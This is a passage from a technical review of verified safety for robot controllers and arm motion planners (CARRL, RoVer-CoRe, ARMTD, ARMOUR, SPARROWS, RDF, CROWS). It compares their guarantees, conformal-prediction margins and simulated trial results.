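| Pass | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Detour | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The robot takes the detour with the loose bound but passes when the input set is cut at zero. The error's effect on the ranking matters more than its size. For example, the robot would still make the right choice if both bounds were 0.15 too low.

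CARRL also bounds how much reward can be lost through its choice of action. The Q-value of the true best action is at most the highest upper bound among all actions, so the loss is at most that upper bound minus the chosen action's lower bound. In the example with the cut, this gives 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, although the actual loss is zero because passing is always the best action. The bound is higher than the actual loss because the formula compares the best outcome at one obstacle position with the worst outcome at another.

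All these guarantees apply to the network's predictions. The CARRL paper assumes that training has produced the correct Q-values, but acknowledges that this is not exactly true in practice. The network also learned its Q-values from perfect measurements, so they do not account for sensing errors at later steps. A high lower bound is a good reason to prefer an action, but it does not prove that the robot will avoid a collision.

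Everett and colleagues tested CARRL in simulation on a robot that moves at 1 m/s and chooses among 11 heading changes to avoid another moving agent. Collisions became less frequent as the assumed error in the other agent's position grew. The average reward rose until the assumed error reached about 0.1 m, then dropped sharply above about 0.2 m. At 2 m, the robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. The reward dropped partly because the bounds are looser for wide input sets. By acting cautiously, the robot also entered situations unlike its training data, where the network's predictions were less reliable.

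The paper also tested tighter bounds in the same simulation. These take more computation because they are found by linear programming. For assumed errors below 0.1, they led to the same action as the original bounds more than 99% of the time.

### Seven seconds or nine

The case for tighter bounds is stronger when the uncertainty is large. In their 2020 paper on partitioning, Everett and colleagues returned to the task of avoiding another agent, with an error of up to 0.5 m in that agent's position at every time step. The network had 11 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 11 outputs, one for each action. The robot made a wide detour and reached its goal in 9 seconds with linear bounds on the whole input set, but took 7 seconds with greedy splitting. It avoided the other agent in both cases.

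The paper's introduction describes this as a 22% improvement in navigation efficiency, which is (9 − 7)/9. The paper reports no further runs, averages or starting positions for the comparison. The result shows that a loose estimate can slow a robot down, as in the two-action example, but one pair of simulated trips is not enough to determine how often this happens or the average delay.

The agents were also mobile robots moving on a flat floor. An arm must keep all its links clear of obstacles, and it usually receives continuous commands, while CARRL compares a short list of actions. The paper leaves open the extension to continuous actions. If arms behave similarly, tighter bounds should help most when a camera locates an obstacle poorly, and much less when the only uncertainty is a fraction of a degree in each joint.

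### Hamilton-Jacobi verification

CARRL evaluates one decision at a time. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, check a fixed controller over a whole period of time. They treat the sensing error as an opponent that picks the most harmful error within its limits at every moment. If π is the controller, the machine follows

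dx/dt = f(x, π(x + e))

so the command depends on the reading x + e while the motion starts from the true state x.

Their method, RoVer-CoRe, works backwards from failure. It assigns each state a value V, the smallest margin to the failure region that the opponent can force before time runs out. It does this on a grid of states:

1. At the final time, V is the current distance to the failure region, with negative values inside the region.
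2. One time step earlier, the program finds the error at each grid point that makes V fall fastest as the machine moves.
3. It updates V, making sure that V never exceeds the current distance to failure.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the starting time.

States with V above zero are safe against every permitted sequence of errors. If the calculation finds the worst errors exactly, it can also produce a sequence of errors that leads to failure from any other state.

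For a simple controller, a formula gives the worst error. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the commands the network could give for any reading within the error limits, then let the opponent choose any command within those bounds. This can only make the result more cautious. But the grid gives an approximate solution whose accuracy depends on the grid spacing, and unlike the Taylor-model tools, the method does not add a proven allowance for the approximation error.

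The first test concerned an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula with two adjustable gains uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 m from the centreline within 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator and chose error limits that covered a given share of them. The aircraft was safe from its starting position with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, the original controller failed, but some other settings of the gains remained safe. Each calculation took 2 seconds or less.

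The second test simulated a lunar rover driving at 1 m/s in the dark, with a position error that grew by 0.1 m per second in each direction. It compared an expert controller stored as a table with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network had a larger unsafe set, partly because it imitated the expert imperfectly and partly because its bounds were loose. For the expert controller, Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 random simulations from each grid state. These missed many unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found, probably because random errors tend to cancel out, while the worst sequences push the rover steadily in one direction.

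Lin and colleagues also compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets step by step, on a rover with one obstacle and errors of up to 0.5 m and 0.1 radians. NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The ratio grows because of the wrapping effect, which a fixed grid avoids. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor. NNV enclosed its sets in a box at every step, which is not the best available set representation. A tighter setting reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0 but became impractical for longer horizons.

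The grid is also the main obstacle to using the method on arms. The aircraft and the rover each have three state variables, while a two-joint arm has four and a seven-joint arm has 14. At 100 points per variable, the seven-joint arm would need 10^28 grid points. Even if its motors followed speed commands perfectly, so that only the seven angles mattered, it would need 10^14. Bounding the rover's controllers at 10^8 points took about half an hour. At that rate, the arm would take about 57 years.

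### When sensor errors have no hard limit

Many sensor errors follow a bell curve, which has no maximum, so covering every possible error would require an unbounded input set, as the CARRL paper acknowledges. It suggests bounding the error at twice the standard deviation given in the sensor's datasheet, which covers about 95% of readings.

If seven joints have independent, normally distributed errors, each reading falls within two standard deviations about 95% of the time, but all seven do so only 72% of the time. Widening the range to three standard deviations raises this to 98%. The sensor's datasheet may also describe only random noise, whereas backlash or a badly calibrated camera can shift every reading in the same direction.

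Lin and colleagues reply that the limits can always be made wide enough to contain all the errors that occur in use, though this makes the results more conservative. Their taxiing test applies this idea in practice by setting the limits from measured errors. The limits cover 99.68% of errors, but this is not the probability that the aircraft stays safe. At ten images a second, and with independent errors, there is a 47% chance that at least one error in 20 seconds exceeds the limits. However, a single large error will rarely push the aircraft off the runway, because the calculation assumes the most harmful error at every moment. The proof holds whenever the errors stay within the limits, but it does not establish how likely that is, which depends on the sensor.

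In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) let the limits change with the robot's uncertainty about its state. They study a safety filter, a program that overrides the normal controller when the robot comes too close to danger. Applying such a filter to the estimated state alone is unsound because the true state may already be unsafe when the filter acts. Their filter therefore tracks both the estimate and its standard deviation, and enlarges the obstacle by κ standard deviations. If the errors in two position coordinates follow a bell curve and the robot estimates their size correctly, κ = 3 gives at least a 98.9% chance that the robot is clear of the obstacle at any given moment. They do not prove a similar figure for a whole trip.

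In 2,000 simulated flights past an obstacle, a quadrotor with the ordinary filter collided 70.8% of the time. With the new filter, it collided in 1.55% of flights at κ = 2 and never at κ = 3. An ordinary filter with a large fixed margin also prevented every collision, but for κ = 3 it kept the quadrotor an average of 0.79 m from the obstacle, compared with 0.49 m for the new filter. The main benefit of tracking the uncertainty was therefore that the quadrotor could safely fly closer to the obstacle. Paudel and Borquez computed the new filter's safe set with a trained neural network, which can handle more state variables than a grid but only approximates the set. The guarantee therefore also depends on how well the network was trained.

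### Arms with camera and encoder errors

*VersaCamVLA* (2026) tested robot policies on simulated arms with cameras moved to positions the policies had not encountered in training. The average success rate of π0.5, a policy that combines vision, language and action, fell by 16 percentage points, while that of a policy designed for changing camera positions fell by only 0.8 points. These results cover only sampled camera positions, so they do not bound what the arm might do at others.

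Huang and colleagues came closer to a guarantee, using a simulated arm that puts a bowl in a drawer and closes it. Propagating every possible image through the large vision network would have given a set too wide to be useful. They therefore left that network unchanged, compressed its output to 32 numbers, and propagated a box around those numbers through the small network that chooses the arm's motion. During training, they penalized the width of the resulting set of commands.

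They then measured how much random camera errors of up to 1° and 1 mm changed the commands, and used conformal prediction to set a margin that should hold for 99% of new trials. Across three training runs, the median margin was 0.111 in the policy's command units, compared with 0.191 after ordinary training and 0.138 after training against the worst errors that a search could find.

After the new training, the guaranteed set was typically about 16 times as wide as the largest change that a search could find within the same box. For the other methods, the ratio exceeded 500. The 32-number box was estimated from sampled camera errors, so even a tight set would not have covered every camera pose. The test also changed only the camera at stored states of the robot and scene, so it measured errors in individual groups of commands but not how those errors would move the arm and change the next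 camera images.

*Learning-Based Progressive Barrier Control for Robot Manipulators with Initial Errors* (2025) tested encoder error in simulation. It gave an arm's controller joint readings that were wrong by up to 0.002 radians (0.11°) and correctly judged the controller's performance by the true joint angles rather than the readings. The paper's mathematical guarantee does not cover these runs.

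For cameras, a full guarantee would have to start from the image. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) computes a set of camera poses that is guaranteed to contain the true one, and describes such guarantees from an image alone as largely unexplored. A planner could use such a set as its input set, without relying on a datasheet or a sample of past errors.

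## Simulated planning with exact arm kinematics

A planner for a well-measured rigid arm does not need a network's reachable set. The arm's geometry gives the position of every link for any joint angles, so a program can use it to bound the swept volume, which is all the space the arm occupies during a motion. If that bound does not touch any obstacle, an arm that matches the geometry will not collide. Trials of such planners also measure how often the arm reaches its goal, which shows how much loose sets hinder planning.

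### ARMTD: short motions that end in a stop

*Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (Holmes, Kousik and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner of this kind, ARMTD. It computes a new plan every half second, while the arm carries out the previous one. Each one-second plan ends with a half-second braking manoeuvre, which the arm performs only if no new plan is ready.

Each joint has one free number per plan, its acceleration k. If the joint starts at speed v, its speed after t seconds is

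v + k·t, for t from 0 to 0.5

2(1 − t)(v + 0.5k), for t from 0.5 to 1

The joint starts at velocity v, accelerates at a constant rate k for half a second, and then brakes steadily to a stop, turning by 0.75v + 0.25k in total. If it starts from rest and |k| is at most π/24 rad/s² (7.5°/s²), it ends within 1.9° of where it began.

The planner works as follows:

1. Before the robot starts, the program computes joint reachable sets. They contain the sine and cosine of a joint's angle during each interval of 0.01 seconds, for every permitted k.
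2. At the start of each plan, it rotates these sets to match the joints' actual angles and multiplies them along the arm, as in ordinary forward kinematics. This gives a set for every link and interval that contains the whole link.
3. It compares the link sets with the obstacles, which gives conditions on the accelerations.
4. An optimizer looks for accelerations that meet the conditions and bring the arm as close as possible to a waypoint.
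5. If the optimizer finds none in time, the arm brakes as the previous plan prescribes.

The calculation stays small because each joint's motion depends only on its own acceleration. An extra joint adds one factor to the product in step 2, whereas in a grid it would multiply the number of cells. The short intervals also help, because a joint turning at 1 rad/s moves only 0.57° in 0.01 seconds, less than the sensor error in the two-joint example at the start.

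ARMTD stores its joint sets as zonotopes, which have the form c + Az like the tilted parallelograms used for closed loops, but with more columns in A. One component of z represents k, so choosing a value of k fixes that component and leaves only the part of the set that belongs to the chosen motion. For example, if a single joint swings a 1 m arm from rest, the permitted motions end along a 6.5 cm arc. Choosing k reduces this arc to a single end point plus a small allowance for approximation errors, and only this smaller set has to be clear of obstacles.

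To test a link against an obstacle, the program writes the link's set as

x(k) + B

where x(k) is a point that depends on the chosen accelerations, and B is a fixed shape that covers everything else, including the link's own size. The link misses the obstacle if x(k) lies outside a copy of the obstacle enlarged by B. If the enlarged copy has flat faces, it consists of the points p with Np ≤ d, so the condition is

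largest entry of N·x(k) − d > 0

With six links, 100 intervals and 20 obstacles, there are 12,000 conditions on six accelerations. A graphics processor prepares the sets and conditions in 20 to 40 milliseconds, and the optimizer takes another 100 to 200 milliseconds when it finds a solution.

The safety proof is by induction. An arm that starts at rest and clear of obstacles has a safe plan, which is to stay there. Every later plan has passed the test for its full second, including the stop, so the arm always has a tested way to halt. The proof assumes that the obstacles stand still, that the program knows a region containing each one, and that the arm follows its plan exactly. Holmes and colleagues note that existing controllers can follow such plans to within about 0.01 radians, or 1 cm at a reach of 1 m, but the sets do not include this error.

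The motors must also be able to brake as planned. With the settings in the paper, a joint at its top speed of π rad/s would have half a second to stop. Stopping that fast requires a deceleration of 2π rad/s², six times the acceleration limit listed for the joints.

Holmes and colleagues tested ARMTD on six joints of a simulated Fetch arm, in 100 scenes with 4 to 40 boxes as obstacles. The arm reached its goal in 84 scenes and stopped safely in the other 16. They also ran CHOMP, an established optimizer that heavily penalizes contact with obstacles but does not strictly forbid it. CHOMP reached the goal in 82 scenes and produced a colliding motion in the other 18. Since the theorem already rules out collisions for ARMTD in simulation, the main result is how often it reaches the goal.

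### ARMOUR: uncertain masses and imperfect tracking

An arm strays from its plan if its controller relies on slightly wrong masses, for instance after picking up an object of unknown weight. *Can't Touch This* (Michaux, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) extends ARMTD to allow for this. Its planner, ARMOUR, includes a controller that keeps the tracking error within a proven limit for all masses in a given range. The planner widens every motion by that limit before it computes the link sets.

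The combined error in angle and speed stays below √(2V/σ), where V is a threshold in the controller and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the arm's mass matrix, which describes how strongly the joints resist acceleration. With V = 0.01 and σ = 5.1, this limit is 0.063, and a controller gain of 5 reduces it to 0.0125 radians (0.72°) for each joint's angle. On a straight arm with links of 0.6 m and 0.4 m, errors of this size in both joints could move the hand by 17.5 mm. This angle limit is about 16 times the rounding error of the encoder in the previous section, so tracking error can matter far more than sensor resolution.

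Michaux and colleagues estimated σ by sampling a million postures, so its true value could be smaller. The effect is probably tiny, since a 1% smaller σ would raise the limit by only 0.5%, but a complete proof needs a guaranteed lower bound on σ. The proof also assumes that the controller updates continuously, although a real arm typically holds each command for a millisecond.

ARMOUR also bounds the torques that each plan could require and rejects plans that exceed the motors' limits. This check also covers the braking manoeuvre, so it closes the gap in ARMTD's settings.

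In 100 simulated scenes with 13 to 40 obstacles, a seven-joint Kinova arm reached 92 goals with ARMOUR and 72 with ARMTD, without a collision in either case. ARMOUR had to allow for a 3% error in every link's mass, while ARMTD had the exact values and tracked its plans perfectly. Michaux and colleagues think ARMOUR did better because its link sets are tighter. These are polynomial zonotopes, curved sets that the verification tool CORA also uses. But ARMOUR also chooses from a different family of motions, so the tighter sets may not explain the whole gain.

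### SPARROWS: covering the arm with spheres

Part of ARMTD's looseness comes from the length of the links. When a link turns, some parts of it move farther than others, so each part's position depends on the product of k and that part's place along the link. This product cannot be included in x(k), which has to be a single point. The 2020 version therefore puts the product into B and allows for every permitted k, even after the optimizer has chosen one.

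The excess grows with the range of accelerations. For a 0.4 m link that starts from rest, one joint can add 0.7 cm of unnecessary width at the ends of the link if k is at most π/24 rad/s², and 2.6 cm if k can reach π/6 rad/s². Other joints closer to the base can add similar amounts.

Michaux, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Planning for Articulated Robots Using Reachability-based Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*, avoid this problem by tracking only the centres of the joints. Their planner, SPARROWS, builds the arm's set from them:

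1. It bounds the position of each joint's centre during each time interval. This gives a point that depends on k, plus a small box of errors.
2. It encloses the box in a sphere and adds that sphere's radius to the radius of one that covers the physical joint.
3. It assumes that each link fits inside the shape formed by stretching a skin around the spheres at its two ends, and covers this shape with a row of spheres.

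Once the optimizer has chosen k, the links follow from the joint positions, so their turning adds no extra width. The row of spheres does add some. To cover a cylinder of radius r and length L, n evenly spaced spheres need a radius of

√(r² + (L/2n)²)

For a link 5 cm in radius and 30 cm long, the sphere radius is 5.8 cm with five spheres and 5.2 cm with ten. The excess over the link's radius does not depend on the range of accelerations. Using more spheres reduces the excess but requires more distance calculations.

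A sphere misses an obstacle if the distance from its centre to the obstacle exceeds its radius. SPARROWS computes this distance exactly for obstacles with flat faces. It projects the centre onto the plane of each face that the centre lies beyond. If a projected point is on the obstacle, the distance to that point is the answer. Otherwise, the nearest point is on an edge, and SPARROWS takes the smallest distance to any edge. It can list the faces and edges once before planning starts, whereas ARMTD must enlarge the obstacle again for every link and interval in every plan.

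### What looser sets cost

The SPARROWS trials measure this effect most directly, because SPARROWS and ARMTD both guarantee safety, use the same type of motion and head for waypoints on a straight line to the goal. The arm was a simulated seven-joint Kinova among randomly placed cubes with 20 cm sides. Each planner had half a second per plan and up to 150 plans to reach the goal. A trial also failed if the planner found no new plan twice in a row. This version of ARMTD used polynomial zonotopes similar to ARMOUR's, so its sets were probably tighter than those of the 2020 version.

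Michaux and colleagues ran 100 scenes for each number of obstacles and repeated them with two acceleration limits. The table gives the number of goals reached and the average time per plan.

| Planner and limit (rad/s²) | 10 obstacles | 20 obstacles | 40 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARROWS, π/24 | 79, 0.14 s | 61, 0.16 s | 34, 0.20 s |
| ARMTD, π/24 | 79, 0.18 s | 50, 0.30 s | 2, 0.45 s |
| SPARROWS, π/6 | 87, 0.16 s | 62, 0.18 s | 40, 0.24 s |
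| ARMTD, π/6 | 56, 0.24 s | 17, 0.38 s | 0, 0.51 s |

Neither planner caused a collision. The higher acceleration limit permits every acceleration that the lower one does, so it should help if the reachable sets are tight and the optimizer works well. SPARROWS improved with the higher limit, but ARMTD reached 23 fewer goals in scenes with 10 obstacles and 33 fewer in scenes with 20. In one narrow passage, both planners' sets fit through at the lower limit, but only SPARROWS' sets fit at the higher limit.

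The effect of looser sets is easiest to see in the scenes with 10 obstacles. ARMTD needed an average of 0.24 seconds per plan there, less than half the time allowed, so lack of time probably explains few of its failures. The difference between 87 and 56 goals is therefore mostly due to looser sets. With 40 obstacles, ARMTD's average planning time exceeded the limit, so we can't tell from the trials how much loose sets and slow computation each contributed. But looser sets can also slow the optimizer, because they leave it a smaller range of acceptable motions to search.

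With a low acceleration limit and few obstacles, ARMTD reached about as many goals as SPARROWS despite its looser sets. Both planners reached 79 goals with one arm among 10 obstacles. With two arms (14 joints in all) and five obstacles, ARMTD reached 96 goals and SPARROWS 92. With three arms and at least 10 obstacles, ARMTD reached none, while SPARROWS reached between 13 and 46. ARMTD usually took longer than the one-second limit to plan in those scenes, so slow planning again contributed to its failures.

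Some of the random scenes may have no solution, so SPARROWS's looseness may not account for every goal it missed. The trials also left out collisions between parts of the same arm.

### Planners without a guarantee

*Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (Kwon, Michaux and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of trial with more planners to test CROWS, a learned version of SPARROWS. The table omits CROWS, and its last column covers 14 scenes modelled on household features.

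| Planner | Time limit | 10 obstacles | 20 obstacles | 40 obstacles | Household (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARROWS | 0.5 s per plan | 87 | 62 | 40 | 14 |
| ARMTD | 0.5 s per plan | 56 | 17 | 0 | 8 |
| CHOMP | 100 s | 76 | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| cuRobo | 2 s | 59 | 45 | 22 | 5 |
| MPOT | none stated | 58 | 23 | 9 | 6 |
| TrajOpt | 30 s | 33 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Every failure of cuRobo, MPOT and TrajOpt was a collision. CHOMP's failures were different here, because it returned no feasible motion in those scenes.

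A collision in this table means that the planned motion hits something in simulation. In practice, a separate collision checker could reject most of these plans before the arm moves. With a perfect checker, cuRobo would reach its goal in 59, 45 and 22 scenes and stay still in the others. It would then be more useful than ARMTD, despite ARMTD's guarantee, but less useful than SPARROWS. However, many checkers test the arm only at separate moments and can miss a brief contact between those moments.

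cuRobo had 2 seconds to plan a whole trip, while SPARROWS could use half a second for each of up to 150 plans, or 75 seconds in all. SPARROWS plans while the arm is moving, so the user does not wait 75 seconds for the arm to start. Still, the table does not show how cuRobo would perform with more time.

The settings of the other planners may matter even more. In the SPARROWS paper, CHOMP reached only 30, 9 and 4 goals in scenes described the same way, compared with 76, 40 and 15 here, but the scores of SPARROWS, ARMTD and TrajOpt are identical in both papers. The same University of Michigan laboratory built SPARROWS and ARMTD and ran both comparisons, and developers usually know best how to tune their own programs. All the results also date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about later versions of the other planners. These doubts apply less to the comparison between SPARROWS and ARMTD,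 because the two had the same time limit, optimizer and guide.

### Safety filters for learned policies

The proofs for ARMTD and its successors do not depend on where the waypoints come from. Holmes and colleagues point out that ARMTD can therefore act as a safety layer on top of a planner that is not itself safe. The same idea works for a learned policy, which proposes a short motion. A filter then adds a braking manoeuvre and computes the swept volume of both. If that volume misses every obstacle, the arm carries out the motion and keeps the new braking manoeuvre in reserve. Otherwise, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that was already approved.

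Filtering is much more practical than verifying the network because the filter checks only the proposed motion. The policy can therefore be a transformer or diffusion model of any size, which most verification tools cannot handle. Engineers can also retrain the policy without a new proof, whereas a proof about a network holds only for one set of weights.

Filtering is also fast. Once SPARROWS has the joint sets, it evaluates all its obstacle conditions in 3 to 5 milliseconds for 10 to 40 obstacles. By comparison, the double-pendulum safety proofs in the verification competition each took over a minute.

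The filter is conservative in its own way, because it requires enough room for the arm to stop. Suppose a joint turns at 1 rad/s, the policy proposes half a second of motion at that speed, and braking takes another half second. The joint turns 0.75 radians before it stops, so a hand 1 m from the joint travels 75 cm. The filter rejects the proposal if an obstacle lies anywhere along that path, even if the policy would have slowed down in time. If the policy makes a new proposal every 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to 35 cm. Stronger brakes or a lower speed would reduce it further.

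A filter can also choose a safe alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting a motion. ARMTD searches for the safe motion that ends closest to the waypoint, so it may slow the arm or guide it partway around an obstacle where a yes-or-no filter would stop it.

When an arm works near people, the obstacles move too, so the filter needs a set that contains every place a person's body could be before the robot has stopped. This set grows quickly with stopping time. If a hand can move at 2 m/s in any direction, it can be anywhere within 1 m after half a second. A filter that allows for this will stop the arm often unless braking is quick or the model of human movement is tight. Stopping also does not rule out contact, because a person can still walk into a stationary arm.

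ARMTD, ARMOUR and SPARROWS all assume that obstacles do not move during a plan. They also need a region that contains each obstacle. If a camera misses an object or misplaces it by more than the allowed error, the filter can approve a motion that hits it.

### Safe motions and finished tasks

The usual objection to filters is that they prevent collisions but do not make the policy finish its task. The ARMTD and ARMOUR trials support this. Both groups tested their planner on seven hard scenes, such as reaching through a small window or from one set of shelves to another, and changed only the program that supplied the waypoints. One program placed the waypoints on a straight line to the goal. The other used RRT*, which finds a path by growing a tree of random motions, and ensured only that the hand would be clear of obstacles.

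| Planner | Straight-line guide | RRT* guide |
|---|---|---|
| ARMTD (2020 trials) | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| ARMOUR (2023 trials) | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

The arm never collided, and it stopped safely whenever it did not finish. With the poor guide, it never finished. A learned policy with the same kind of filter could do as badly if it kept heading straight for the goal.

Tighter reachable sets help only if the guide directs the arm along a workable path. In another test, on 14 hard scenes with a straight-line guide, SPARROWS reached the goal in five scenes and ARMTD in four at the higher acceleration limit. The difference was much larger in the random scenes, where a straight line is more often close to a workable path.

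Stopping can also leave a policy stuck. If the scene has not changed and the policy is deterministic, it proposes the same motion again and the filter rejects it again. In videos by Michaux, Li and colleagues, ARMTD similarly stops safely but never reaches goals that SPARROWS reaches. Frequent stops may also put the policy in situations that were rare in its training data, as caution did in the CARRL experiments.

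In simple cases, engineers can verify the network to prove that the controller completes its task. The competition's proofs, for example, establish that a controller brings a pendulum within its limits on time. So far, such proofs exist only for small networks and simple machines. For a large policy on a seven-joint arm, a filter is more realistic, and engineers have to measure the success rate by experiment.

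Many tasks also require contact. A filter that treats a cup as an obstacle prevents the arm from picking it up. The engineer has to remove the cup from the list of obstacles at the right moment, and after that the filter won't stop the arm from knocking it over.

A task can fail without a collision. In *Serving Time* (2023), Brei, Michaux and colleagues had a Kinova arm carry a loose object on a tray, with random tilts added to the waypoints. ARMOUR steered the arm around the two obstacles, but the object slid off. The team's own planner, WAITR, which adds conditions that keep the object from slipping, completed the task.

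## Planning trials with learned reachable sets and learned dynamics

ARMTD and SPARROWS use an arm's geometry to compute the space it will sweep, and they repeat the calculation for every plan. A trained neural network can approximate the result in about a millisecond. But the planners' safety proofs rely on sets that contain the whole motion, and a predicted set may be slightly too small. Other planners use networks to predict how objects will move, for which there is often no exact formula.

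### A network that predicts clearance

Michaux, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints*, trained a network to predict the distance between an obstacle and the space each link will sweep during a planned motion. They call it a reachability-based signed distance function (RDF), where "signed" means that the distance is negative if the obstacle overlaps the swept space. For a seven-joint Kinova arm, the network takes 24 numbers: the angle, speed and planned acceleration of each joint, and the three coordinates of the obstacle's centre. It returns seven distances, one per link. Every obstacle has to be a cube of one fixed size, so a larger object needs several cubes.

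The training examples came from a slower calculation. For each random motion, a program computed a reachable set for every link and short time interval, enlarged each set by the size of the obstacle, and enclosed each link's sets in a convex hull. Michaux and colleagues prove that the distance from the obstacle's centre to this hull never exceeds the true clearance, so the examples are conservative, but the network only approximates them.

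The guaranteed calculation took 1.59 seconds per obstacle distance, while the network took 1.1 milliseconds, making it about 1,400 times faster. The practical gain is smaller because ARMTD does not use the guaranteed calculation either. In trials with ten obstacles, ARMTD averaged 0.289 seconds per plan and the RDF planner averaged 0.037 seconds, so the network made planning about eight times faster.

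The guarantee no longer holds when a network predicts the clearance. In a test on 1,000 random motions, the network's average error was 0.55 cm, but its largest was 11 cm. The planner requires a predicted clearance of at least 3 cm, which Michaux and colleagues chose as about five times the average error. If the network overestimates a clearance by 11 cm, a motion could meet this requirement and still overlap the hull by 8 cm. They leave a proven bound on the network's error to future work. Partitioning the input space alone is unlikely to provide one, since halving the range of each of the 24 inputs once gives 16.8 million cells.

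The trials also included CHOMP and a simpler distance network that checks the arm at separate moments instead of over the whole motion. The table gives the number of goals reached in 500 trials with ten obstacles, under four time limits per plan.

| Planner | 5 s | 0.3 s | 0.033 s | 0.025 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMTD | 466 | 301 | 0 | 0 |
| Network, separate moments | 357 | 352 | 215 | 15 |
| RDF | 321 | 319 | 306 | 293 |
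| CHOMP | 312 | 301 | 293 | 293 |

CHOMP collided in every trial in which it missed the goal, while the other three planners never collided. With no collisions in 500 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.6% per trial.

When time was plentiful, RDF reached 145 fewer goals than ARMTD. The planner with the simpler network, which used the same 3 cm margin but no convex hull, reached 36 more goals than RDF, probably because it had no hull. For example, if a forearm that starts 0.5 m from the shoulder swings through 0.75 radians, the hull fills in a strip up to 3.5 cm deep on the inside of the curve. The margin probably explains most of the remaining gap of 109 goals. In another test, on a planar arm with six joints, RDF reached 239 of 500 goals and ARMTD reached 358. The obstacles in that test were squares 2.8 cm wide, so a 3 cm margin on each side made them more than three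 times as wide.

RDF is therefore most useful when a robot has to replan very often or has many joints. On a ten-joint planar arm, with 0.3 seconds allowed per plan, RDF reached 242 of 500 goals and ARMTD reached only 6. For a seven-joint arm that replans every half second, the case for RDF is weak. SPARROWS, published a year later, plans in about 0.2 seconds on such an arm and keeps the guarantee.

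### CROWS: learning the spheres

In CROWS, Kwon and colleagues gave the network the easier task of predicting only the centres and radii of the spheres that SPARROWS would compute around the joints. The remaining steps are the same as in SPARROWS. The network doesn't have to learn about obstacles, so the obstacles no longer have to be cubes of one size.

Kwon and colleagues trained CROWS on 800,000 examples, and trained a second network to predict how each sphere's centre moves when the planned accelerations change. The optimizer uses these predictions to choose the next motion to try. An error in them can lead the optimizer to a worse motion, but it cannot make an unsafe motion pass the safety test, which uses only the spheres.

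The next table compares CROWS with SPARROWS in the random scenes and 14 household scenes, with half a second allowed per plan. It lists the number of goals reached and, for the random scenes, the average planning time.

| Planner | 10 obstacles | 20 obstacles | 40 obstacles | Household (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARROWS | 87, 0.16 s | 62, 0.18 s | 40, 0.24 s | 14 |
| CROWS | 87, 0.14 s | 58, 0.16 s | 37, 0.21 s | 13 |
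| CROWS without learned slopes | 83, 0.17 s | 60, 0.20 s | 30, 0.24 s | 12 |

CROWS never collided. With 100 scenes per column, differences of three or four goals could easily be due to chance, so CROWS performed about as well as SPARROWS, the method it imitates. It was only slightly faster, and only when it used the learned slopes. SPARROWS evaluated its obstacle conditions slightly faster than CROWS did. On a seven-joint arm, CROWS therefore gives up a guarantee that holds with certainty to save 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per plan. Kwon and colleagues hope to extend it to humanoid robots, where it might save more time.

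### How conformal prediction sets the margin

To make up for the network's errors, CROWS enlarges every predicted sphere by a margin. Suppose SPARROWS would compute a sphere with centre c and radius r, and the network predicts centre c′ and radius r′. The point of the true sphere farthest from c′ is at a distance of |c − c′| + r. The enlarged prediction contains the whole true sphere if its radius is at least that large, so the smallest sufficient margin is

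δ = max(|c − c′| + r − r′, 0)

If the centres are 0.4 cm apart, the true radius is 5.8 cm and the predicted radius is 5.7 cm, then the margin δ is 0.5 cm. If the predicted radius is instead 6.3 cm, no margin is needed.

Conformal prediction turns such scores into a margin that holds with a chosen probability. Kwon and colleagues computed δ for each joint on 100,000 random cases held out of training, and ranked the scores from smallest to largest. The score for a new case from the same random source is equally likely to take any of the 100,001 places in the ranking. If the margin is set to the 99,901st smallest score, the new score will not exceed it with a probability of at least 99,901/100,001, or 99.9%. This argument works for any network, however inaccurate, because a less accurate network gets a larger margin.

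The 99.9% is an average over all possible random draws of the calibration set, so an unlucky draw could give a margin that is too small. With 100,000 cases, though, the true miss rate for a joint will nearly always be close to the intended 0.1%, between 0.08% and 0.12%.

The margins were 0.05, 0.18, 0.35, 0.44, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.75 cm, from the moving joint nearest the base to the end of the arm. The sphere at the base never moves, so it needs no margin. Kwon and colleagues give a mean error of 0.87 cm for the predicted centres, which is larger than every margin. This is probably a total over the joints, because an average of 0.87 cm per joint would have produced larger scores.

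These margins are much smaller than RDF's 3 cm, which helps explain why CROWS loses so few goals. They are also better justified, because they come from the upper end of the measured errors rather than from a multiple of the average.

### From one interval to a whole trip

Let ε be the chance that the enlarged sphere for one joint fails to contain the true one. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for an arm with seven joints and therefore eight spheres, the enlarged set contains the arm during one time interval with a probability of at least

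(1 − ε)^8

Multiplying the probabilities like this requires the misses at different joints to be independent, which is unlikely because one network predicts all the spheres from the same inputs. The union bound holds without independence. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the probability of containment is at least 1 − 8ε. For ε = 0.001, both formulas give 0.9920, so the gap in the proof has almost no effect on the number.

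Time is a bigger problem. If a one-second plan has 100 intervals, as in ARMTD, the arm has to stay inside the set in all of them. For N intervals, the union bound is

1 − 8Nε

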